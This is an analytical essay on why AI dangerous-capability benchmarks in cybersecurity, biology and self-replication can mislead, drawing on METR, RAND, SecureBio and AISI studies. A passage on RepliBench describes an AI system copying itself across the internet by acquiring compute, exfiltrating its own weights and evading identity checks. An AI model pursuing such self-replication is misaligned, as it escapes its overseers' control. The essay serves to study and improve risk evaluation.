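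In an isolated task, someone has also chosen the goal, gathered the relevant files and removed most of what doesn't matter before the model starts. In a real operation, the attacker has to do this work, connect each step to the next and notice when an earlier step has gone wrong. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) similarly argues that RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments, can't show whether a model could work as an AI researcher, because it tests only modestly sized, clearly defined coding tasks that don't interact.

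*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) similarly describes existing cyber benchmarks as focused on isolated aspects of security. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends simulated environments and multi-step scenarios, which can reveal whether a model can chain actions and decide with partial information. The work that isolated tests leave out isn't necessarily the limiting step, but it was a common point of failure in scBench-Long, where agents often completed much of an analysis and then drew the wrong conclusion.

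By contrast, METR prefers tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, and wants some that would take more than 20. It also wants much of the difficulty to come from mundane problems such as messy data or a broken software installation. In its guide, METR asks for "a diverse range of bottlenecks". It also tells people who propose a task to list the hard steps.

However, these are bottlenecks for the AI agent. METR wants variety because, if every task depended on web browsing, a small improvement in browsing could make the total score jump. A suite can include many different obstacles for the agent and still omit the obstacle that stops attackers.

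### Illegal steps and dangerous information

METR strictly requires that its test tasks not involve the agent doing anything dangerous, illegal or unethical in the real world. This excludes buying controlled materials, deceiving real victims and damaging systems that people depend on. For some threats, these are among the steps where attackers most often get caught or give up, though we can't assume this without evidence about the particular threat.

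A model may refuse a realistic attack task on ethical grounds, even in a safe simulation, and the evaluators then learn nothing about its ability. METR therefore prefers tasks that also *appear* harmless, but acknowledges that this has to be traded off against relevance to the threat. In the third row of the table, the original task is to attack a system, and the replacement is to repair one. Both require finding the flaw, but only the attack requires using it against a system that someone may be defending.

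Evaluators may also be unable to safely publish their most relevant questions, because a detailed question about the hardest part of a biological threat could itself help an attacker. Ho and Berg found that developers often describe their unpublished tests too briefly for outsiders to tell what the tests measure. They accept that secrecy is sometimes justified, but doubt that this explains all the missing detail. For example, Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores in one of its trials, which seems harmless to disclose. If a developer doesn't disclose which steps a test covers, outsiders can't check whether it includes the limiting one.

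### Steps that need people, laboratories or networks

Limited budgets remove some of the same steps. METR prefers tasks that run on one virtual machine without human involvement, though it will make exceptions for especially good ones. Its example protocol is meant to be practical for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. In the second row of the table, these limits lead to a set of logs replacing a live company network. The model then starts with the information that an attack has taken place and can study the evidence without time pressure, while a real security team has to pick out the attack from ordinary activity.

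In biology, cost excludes most hands-on work from testing. Ho and Berg note that physical laboratory trials are expensive, and they were not surprised that the tests developers reported in mid-2025 did not include them. Text-based trials can't measure the physical skill people learn by doing experiments. They also provide little evidence about access to well-equipped laboratories, which virology experts describe as expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

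Critics of the developers' tests regard these as major obstacles. Ho and Berg are less certain, because many people already have access to laboratories and experts don't seem to consider physical skill much more important than other bottlenecks. A high score on a written test can't settle the disagreement, because written tests leave out the steps in dispute, which are too expensive to test.

### Tests that evaluators inherit

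Once a set of questions exists, other evaluators can reuse it with little effort and compare their models with earlier ones. Ho and Berg suggest that this is why developers still use biological benchmarks on which models already score close to full marks. But a reused test keeps its designers' choices, which they may have made for a different purpose. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for instance, contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Its designers wanted to help researchers remove such knowledge from models. Ho and Berg find that many of its questions resemble a science quiz more than practical work.

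Gekker and colleagues found a similar mismatch in cybersecurity. Several groups have tested models on challenges from CSAW, a capture-the-flag competition for people. Some of these challenges test general computer science, such as finding a way through a maze, and have little connection to any dangerous ability. A model that solves them will get a higher "cyber" score without being more useful to an attacker. Fodor sees a wider problem in that few benchmarks substantially justify their choice of tasks or offer evidence that high scores predict performance on relevant real-world work.

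### How 24 benchmarks became two

The clearest record of these filters in use comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. An expert panel and simulated experts supplied the estimates, which relied on benchmark scores as a measure of what an AI system can do.

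Murray and colleagues list 24 cyber benchmarks and five criteria. They wanted benchmarks that:

- the best models had not already mastered
- other researchers considered credible
- tested abilities relevant to the attack steps, in realistic conditions
- had fixed scoring, without a language model as the judge
- had tasks that could be ranked by difficulty

Only the third criterion concerns the threat itself. The others make scores easier to trust, compare and convert into estimates. Most of the 24 failed because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on language models as graders.

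Murray and colleagues were left with two benchmarks and used one or the other for every factor in all nine models. Cybench contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks, while BountyBench contains 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses. The team generally chose Cybench for factors involving cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for factors that involved exploiting flaws in working systems.

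Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access, money or information. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a benchmark for this as a limitation. For now, they assume that performance on the available tasks gives some indication of how much AI helps with the others.

This assumption can fail in both directions. If a new model became much better at deceiving employees but no better at technical puzzles, its benchmark scores would give no reason to raise the estimates for phishing. If it improved only at the puzzles, the estimates for phishing could rise even though the model was no better at deception. Murray and colleagues wanted realistic tests and excluded most multiple-choice questions for that reason, but they still had no test for a step that is central to some of their scenarios.

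### Why training may widen the gap

The filters that limit which steps evaluators can test could also affect which steps models get better at, because developers need automatic grading for training too. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the results. Training then makes the approaches that led to correct results more likely. A developer can repeat this on a huge number of problems, but only if a program can check the results.

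We therefore expect models to improve fastest at the work that is also easiest for evaluators to score. Successive models would become more like model A in the five-step example, with large gains on the first four steps and little or no gain on the fifth. Developers may also choose designs and training methods that do well on popular benchmarks. Fodor describes one study in which training models on the practice portion of some question sets doubled their performance, while training on certain benchmarks made them worse at others. This shows that gains can be narrow, though his evidence comes from models released before 2025.

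This effect may weaken if language models become good enough at grading open-ended work. A developer could then train a model on such work, and improvements would depend less on what a program can check. The strength of the effect therefore depends on the training methods used, and may change as they do.

### METR's comparisons of tests and human review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scores with human judgements of the same work. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken a human developer between 20 minutes and four hours. METR ran the tests written by the original human author, and separately reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions to see if the project could use them without substantial further work.

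The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. None of the 15 solutions that METR reviewed was ready to use. Four had passed all the tests, but all of these lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

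The sample was small, METR's own staff did the reviewing, and both projects had unusually strict standards. In addition, METR could include only tasks that already had good tests, and these tasks may have been more clearly defined than ordinary programming work. The study therefore could not measure performance on tasks that nobody had found a way to test.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Five models released between 2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes to address 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that uses automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

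Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

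Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that project tests may reject valid solutions because they were written to check one particular change. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on a small sample covering 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of them, so overly strict tests probably don't explain the 24-point gap.

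The gap is good evidence that automatic tests cover only part of the job. It is much weaker evidence for the training effect, because fewer changes will both pass the tests and satisfy a maintainer than will just pass the tests, however the model was trained. To support the training effect, we would need to see models improving faster on the tests than on everything else.

METR found that benchmark scores rose faster than acceptance rates by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. METR calls this weak evidence.

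Measuring the trend in percentage points can also mislead, because the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate can grow even when maintainers accept the same share of passing changes. If they always accept half, and a new model raises the pass rate from 40% to 70%, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 35%. The gap grows from 20 points to 35, although both rates have risen by the same proportion. A fall in the share of passing changes that maintainers accept would be a clearer sign of the training effect.

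METR's breakdown of the rejections doesn't show a steady fall of that kind. Most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, although about as many of its changes passed the tests (61, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). So models with nearly identical scores can differ a lot on the unscored part of the work, and developers can apparently improve that part too.

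Neither study shows that models are incapable of the unscored work. Each model had one attempt without feedback, and METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems. An attacker could also ask for corrections. The newest model in either study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for late-2026 models.

### Software flaws are easy to score and hard to find

A step can be easy to score and still be the limiting one, because an answer can be easy to check but hard to find. Anyone can test whether a combination opens a safe without being able to work out the combination. Software flaws are similar. A program can often confirm within seconds that an attack on a test system worked, but finding the flaw it exploits may take rare skills and a lot of time. Bug bounties suggest that flaws can be hard to find, since companies would have little reason to pay for ones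 that anyone could spot. The size of a bounty doesn't tell us how much the same flaw would cost an attacker, though, because the defender sets it.

For an attacker who has money, staff and equipment but no way into the target, finding a new flaw may be the limiting step. In that case, a benchmark of this ability would measure the step that matters. Gekker and colleagues give this ability as an example of a potentially dangerous capability, because a sudden improvement in it could make critical systems more fragile. Training would make matters worse here, because a model could practise against an automatic check and quickly improve at the step that had been holding attackers back.

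The attacker can use the same check. If each attempt costs little money and is private, the attacker can run the model many times and keep only the flaws that work. As with retries in the five-step example, a low success rate per attempt may then be enough. A benchmark that allows only one attempt could therefore falsely reassure readers about a step it otherwise measures well.

Easily scored steps therefore tend to be easy, but not always, so evaluators have to check this for each threat. They also have to make sure that a task tests the difficult part of the step. As Gekker and colleagues explain, a model that saw a flaw during training may solve the task from memory, and a model with internet access may look the flaw up. Either way, the evaluators would be testing whether the model can use a known flaw, not whether it can discover a new one. Removing internet access prevents the search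 but also takes away something that real attackers have.

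## False alarms: high scores on steps that were not the obstacle

In early 2023, AI models scored below human experts on most biology question sets. By mid-2025 they scored above the experts, and developers began to treat their newest models as possible aids to biological weapons. The scores were a false alarm if the obstacle for a novice making such a weapon is laboratory work rather than knowledge that a chatbot can supply. In that case, the models had improved mainly at steps that weren't holding novices back.

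### What the question sets test

Ho and Berg found that developers relied most on three published question sets. One was the quiz-like Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Another was LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse created to test whether a model would make a useful research assistant, so it draws on published information that applies to biology in general. Its ProtocolQA questions are about errors in laboratory procedures, and its other questions cover reading figures, handling genetic sequences and planning experiments.

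SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to the threat because its troubleshooting questions draw on practical experience. By June 2025, the best models were close to full marks on WMDP and much of LAB-Bench. VCT scores still had room to rise, but OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% on the VCT's 322 questions, about level with teams of leading virologists.

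Ho and Berg argue that, as with a bottleneck assessment, a bad score on these tests is more informative than a good one. Developers could therefore use below-expert scores to help rule out danger until models overtook the experts. A score above the experts' removes that argument for safety and also provides evidence of danger, but these are different effects and are easy to confuse.

### Hands-on skill and access to a laboratory

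Sceptics object that the question sets don't test the physical part of tacit knowledge or access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg quote one sceptic who accepts that AI could help with design but calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point". On this view, biology is like the five-step example, with the question sets covering the first four steps and laboratory work as the fifth.

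Ho and Berg think this may overstate the importance of physical skill. They question how experts rank it and point out that some tacit knowledge isn't physical. A virologist who guesses from a written description why an experiment failed is using experience, but not manual skill. Someone who believes that tacit knowledge protects us should therefore give some weight to high model scores on the VCT. Other biosecurity researchers consider tacit knowledge an even weaker barrier.

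Another obstacle may be a lack of motive, which no test of ability would reveal. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. If that is why attacks are so rare, giving everyone expertise could matter a lot, because it would reach those few. The size of the effect would depend on how many of them there are, which a biology score doesn't measure.

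### Novices at a computer

Two studies published in February 2026 tested what novices could do with models from roughly the same period. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices working only at a computer. It compared people who could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with people who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT and LAB-Bench.

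Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy worked on the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding and design problems. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, usually on a single task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. When they had AI access, they could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

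Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. The experts had the internet but no AI, and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices' extra time may explain some of their lead.

A large ratio can also go with a low score. According to Hindustan Times, novices with AI averaged 28% on the VCT. They beat the experts' 22% but still got most questions wrong. They also did worse than o3 alone, which scored 43.8%, although o3 was one of the models they could use. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone outscored novices with AI on many of the tasks, and conclude that participants weren't getting the best available help from the models. So users may fail to draw on part of what a model can do, even before any laboratory work begins.

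The measured uplift may be too large because participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and because some had experience testing or prompting language models. It may also be too small, because everyone who worked on one of the design problems received the most important research paper for it, a head start the internet group would not normally have. The study is good evidence of substantial uplift on tasks of this kind, but the exact multiple depends on these details of the design.

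### Novices in a laboratory

In the other study, novices had to do the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

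The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no instructions, and made them pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that stood in for a dangerous one. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

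| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The AI group did no better on the main measure. It did somewhat better at growing cells, and succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among regular attenders, the difference in success was statistically significant (P = 0.025), but growing cells was one of several tasks, and the test was one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit from AI. Among all participants, the difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059).

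Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that the AI group was ahead in the number of people completing 21 of them. These results are not independent, because people can reach a later step only by completing the earlier ones, so a group that starts more tasks tends to stay ahead. Still, the pattern looks much like model A in the five-step example. AI helped people get further through the sequence, and a test that gave credit for each step would have shown an improvement that the count of finished sequences did not.

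Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes moderate harm, no effect and a large benefit.

The factor of 1.42 is a prediction for a new task that nobody in the trial attempted, so it would be a mistake to cube it using the chain formula and infer an almost threefold increase for the core sequence. For the core tasks, the same model gives an estimated factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

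### How surprising the laboratory result was

Before anyone knew the result of the wet-lab study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virology experts were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

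The gap between the forecasts and the trial's result is probably the best available measure of the false alarm in biology. Informed people expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no sign of that on its main measure. They also underestimated the difficulty of the work, expecting more novices to succeed without AI than actually did.

However, the result changed their view of the overall danger only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and many such outbreaks would involve trained people, so a trial of novices could affect only part of the total.

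Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks and only 5% of the internet group did. Given this fivefold uplift, the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. They apparently expected other obstacles, and other kinds of actor, to dilute the effect of even a very large improvement at these tasks.

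### What held the novices back

The chatbots' own mistakes complicate a natural reading of the two studies, that AI helps with knowledge and hands-on skill is the bottleneck. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, comes close to this reading when it suggests that uplift "may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory execution."

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws too sharp a contrast, because some of the failures in the laboratory trial began at a computer. Hong and colleagues found that models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

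Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at this task more closely in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they read participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. These choices required only analysis, so one would expect a language model to help.

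In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. Only 12 completed the task, and the drop from 56 to 12 had made hands-on work look like the obstacle.

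| | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Made the right choice | 56 of 60 (93%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Then succeeded at the hands-on work | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |
| Headroom of the choice | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Headroom of the hands-on work | 4.7 | 2.4 |

These counts give the headroom for each obstacle. In the original analysis, perfect advice would have added almost no successes, while perfect laboratory skill would have raised the number almost fivefold. In the reanalysis, the two obstacles are nearly equal in size, and perfect advice could have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right materials.

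Models that did well on written questions about laboratory work still gave novices bad advice on an analytical step. The novices may have left out important details or failed to notice that an answer was wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers. The written questions may therefore have overstated how well models could guide a novice even through the parts of the work that need no physical skill.

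Physical skill still seems to have mattered. More than half of those who made the right choice failed at the hands-on work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows physical technique better than text does. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

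### What the two studies can't settle

The uplift intervals for the two studies narrowly miss overlapping, since the computer study's begins at 2.63 and the laboratory trial's ends at 2.62. This gap is not strong evidence that AI helps less in a laboratory, because the computer study measured accuracy on questions and the laboratory trial measured success at physical tasks. The participants and their amounts of practice also differed. The age of the models probably doesn't explain the gap, because the main ones were available in both studies.

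The bigger problem is that only nine people in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data don't clearly rule out AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

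SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that people will read such a trial as showing no risk when its design could not have detected the risk. The laboratory result is strong evidence against the very large uplift that many experts expected from mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence against a moderate uplift.

The trial also left out obstacles that a real novice would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the results into a complete project, so the trial could overstate a novice's chances. But it could also understate the chances of a determined attacker, who might spend more than eight weeks on the work or learn to use the models better than participants did after four hours of training. Ho and Berg had anticipated both problems in 2025, when they warned that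 even laboratory trials might not settle the question.

### Whether recent progress is on the easy steps

If models improved only on tasks that were already easy, we would learn little about the threat from rising scores. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for RAND in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* by looking at individual tasks instead of total scores. They used item response theory, a statistical method that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each task is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones.

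Many tasks no longer distinguished between the models, but Ellison and colleagues found harder ones that still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are theoretically relevant to real-world risk, which is evidence that not all progress in biology is progress on easy steps. An evaluator who dismissed a rising score because the test had once consisted mostly of quiz questions could miss a real change.

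Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because once models answer every easy question correctly, any further gain has to come from the hard ones. The overlap between the hard tasks and the ones thought to matter for risk is more informative. But "hard" here means hard for models, and the link to risk is a theory about the tasks. Answers to written tasks can't show whether help with those tasks would get an attacker past the limiting step.

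The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives a more concrete reason to expect change. They found models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and handle poorly written questions better. If bad advice was about half the problem in the DNA task, better advice could raise the success rate considerably.

No one appears to have tested this by repeating the trial with 2026 models. Money is probably not the main reason, since METR puts the cost of the original trial at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for LAB-Bench. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result but not the reanalysis expected only 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. The reanalysis might have led them to expect more.

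Developers have started to build written tests that are closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require agents to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reasons that charts and images chosen for scientific papers may be less ambiguous than what scientists see every day. A good score on this test would be better evidence that a model can advise someone whose experiment has failed, though that person would still have to do the physical work.

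### Anthropic's precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, weapons such as a pandemic pathogen. Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, where the AI group did no better than the internet group on the main measure. Someone could read this result as a sign that Anthropic raised a false alarm.

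Anthropic called the decision precautionary and provisional. It didn't say that the model had crossed the threshold, only that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". That claim was about the evidence available in May 2025, when models were doing well on the question sets and nobody had run a large laboratory trial. A later trial can show that the danger was smaller than people feared without showing that Anthropic could have known this at the time.

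Ho and Berg reached a similar conclusion shortly after the decision. They did not think the existing tests were strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they judged the precaution largely justified because the tests made the danger plausible and couldn't exclude it. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Google also strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training.

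A precaution can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm that a safeguard would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguard. Ignoring other benefits, the safeguard is worth having when

p × H > C

The forecasters estimated the risk of outbreaks that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. Reducing the probability of a $1 trillion outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2% would prevent an expected $1 billion in damage. No one has shown that Anthropic's safeguards have an effect of that size, but the calculation shows why a small probability can justify a large expense. SecureBio similarly argues that, in testing, wrongly ruling out a biological danger is far worse than wrongly suspecting one.

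Precautions also have drawbacks, including refusals to answer legitimate scientific questions. "We can't rule it out" could justify almost any restriction indefinitely, since no test can exclude every danger. A developer can avoid this by saying in advance which results would lead it to relax its safeguards and which would lead it to strengthen them. METR similarly urges developers to think about what results should trigger safeguards. It also advises them to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because the filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

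The false alarm was the belief that high scores meant novices could already do the work. The laboratory trial is strong evidence against any public claim in mid-2025 that a chatbot could turn an untrained person into a capable virologist. Anthropic's decision did not depend on that claim.

### Self-replication

A similar gap between scores and real danger appears in tests of whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divided this threat into four parts: getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's own files, installing them on new computers, and keeping the copies running. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 86 tasks in 20 groups.

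Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups on the hardest version of the tasks. Models could rent computers from cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

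A model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for renting a computer, but much too generous for an identity check if the provider blocks the account after the first suspicious application.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. AISI still judged that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The test average can overstate the chance of real success because the tests took place in simplified environments, and an average of 60% can include steps that models almost never complete. But AISI's judgement applies to the models of 2025, and an improvement at passing identity checks or keeping copies running would matter more than another rise in the average.

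## False reassurance: untested steps and wrongly named bottlenecks

Low scores can mislead evaluators too. RAND (2024) found that language models did not substantially increase the risk from people planning biological attacks, because the models' problematic answers generally repeated information already on the internet. The researchers limited this conclusion to planning, so inferring from it that the models were safe would also require assuming that planning was the step that stopped attackers.

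A reassuring result can be wrong about the danger in four main ways. For the traveller whose problem is getting a visa, they would look like this:

- Evaluators don't test the limiting step. They find that an assistant is useless at booking flights and packing, and never discover that it writes excellent visa applications.
- Evaluators name the wrong step as limiting. They decide that the obstacle is the price of flights, and feel reassured when the assistant can't find cheap ones.
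- The model fails at steps the actor can do unaided. An assistant that can't pack a suitcase doesn't hold back a traveller who can.
- Several models or tools together do what none of them can do alone. One assistant picks the right type of visa but writes poor letters, while another writes excellent letters but picks the wrong type.

The Frontier Model Forum's list of four limits of bottleneck assessments overlaps with this one. The Forum warns that experts may specify the wrong bottleneck, and gives the example of ideation, which means thinking up new biological threats. An attacker who copies an existing idea doesn't need new ones, so a model's failure on ideation tests may not matter. The model could also still help the attacker in ways that nobody tested.

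The Forum also warns that results depend on the tools a model has. A model could fail a test today and pass it later with tools that don't exist yet, so developers may treat a result as valid only for a limited time. These assessments also look at particular tasks and miss the wider context, including protections outside the AI industry. Overlooking those protections would make evaluators overestimate the danger.

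The list doesn't include a model failing at something the actor can already do, but one of the thresholds the Forum describes is vulnerable to a similar problem. If novices with a model perform well below experts on key technical tasks, developers can treat this as evidence that the bottleneck still holds. The Forum points out that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only when performance approaches expert level. That assumption could be wrong if an attacker needs less than expert skill, for example because they can keep trying until something works.

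The remaining limit the Forum identifies is that evaluators usually test one model at a time. This matters most when a chain has two hard steps. Suppose an unaided actor has a 10% chance of completing each hard step and is certain to complete the others, so the chance of completing the whole chain is 1%. One model raises the chance at the first hard step to 90%, and another does the same for the second. With either model alone, the actor has a 9% chance of completing the chain, and evaluators could correctly report that a serious obstacle remains. With both models, the chance is 81%.

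The models can be of different kinds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in biotechnology to AI-enabled biological tools, which include models trained on biological data. A novice might not know how to use such a tool, and a general-purpose agent might lack its specialised abilities. Testing the agent and the tool separately would not show what the novice could do with an agent that operates the tool.

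### When failing an easy test is reassuring

Developers often assume that if a model fails a test much easier than causing a serious harm, it is unlikely to enable that harm. Righetti (2024) writes in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that a model that fails such a test for biological weapons is "probably safe", but that if it passes, nobody can yet tell whether it is dangerous.

By 2024, models had matched biology PhD students on questions that were hard to answer by searching the internet. But making a weapon takes more than knowledge, so evaluators could turn to a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, on which models still scored far below PhD level. A developer could find that failure reassuring. If a later model passed, Righetti expected people to ask for a harder test, such as guiding a beginner in a real laboratory, and to raise further objections if the model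 passed that too.

Inferring from a failed test that an actor couldn't use the model to cause the harm is sound if causing it requires a model that passes. It requires one only if the actor depends on the model for the task it failed. An actor who can do the task alone, look up the answer or hire someone else doesn't need a model that passes.

A model's failure at a step is more reassuring when that step has more headroom. Suppose a model that fails a step leaves the actor's own chance at that step unchanged. In the earlier five-step example, the unaided actor had an 80% chance at the first step and a 2% chance at the fifth. Failing the first step rules out only a 1.25-fold increase in end-to-end success. Failing all of the first four steps rules out a sixfold increase, but the model could still raise the actor's success fiftyfold by making the fifth step certain. Failing only the fifth step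 is much more reassuring, because the model could then raise the actor's success at most sixfold.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, leads to the same condition:

odds of danger after a failure = odds before × (failure rate of dangerous models / failure rate of harmless models)

Suppose evaluators start with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous, and harmless models fail the test 80% of the time. If the actor needs the model for the tested task, dangerous models might fail only 2% of the time, perhaps because of a grading error or an unlucky attempt. A failure would then lower the probability of danger to about 0.3%. But if the actor doesn't need the model for that task, dangerous models might fail just as often as harmless ones, and a failure would leave the probability at 10%.

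Even a test of a task the actor can do without the model may provide some reassurance, because a model's abilities tend to be correlated. A model that can't answer simple biology questions is unlikely to be a good guide to advanced laboratory work. This is probably the best defence of using easy tests on weak models, but the reasoning is less reliable when a model's abilities are uneven, which specialised training or tools can cause.

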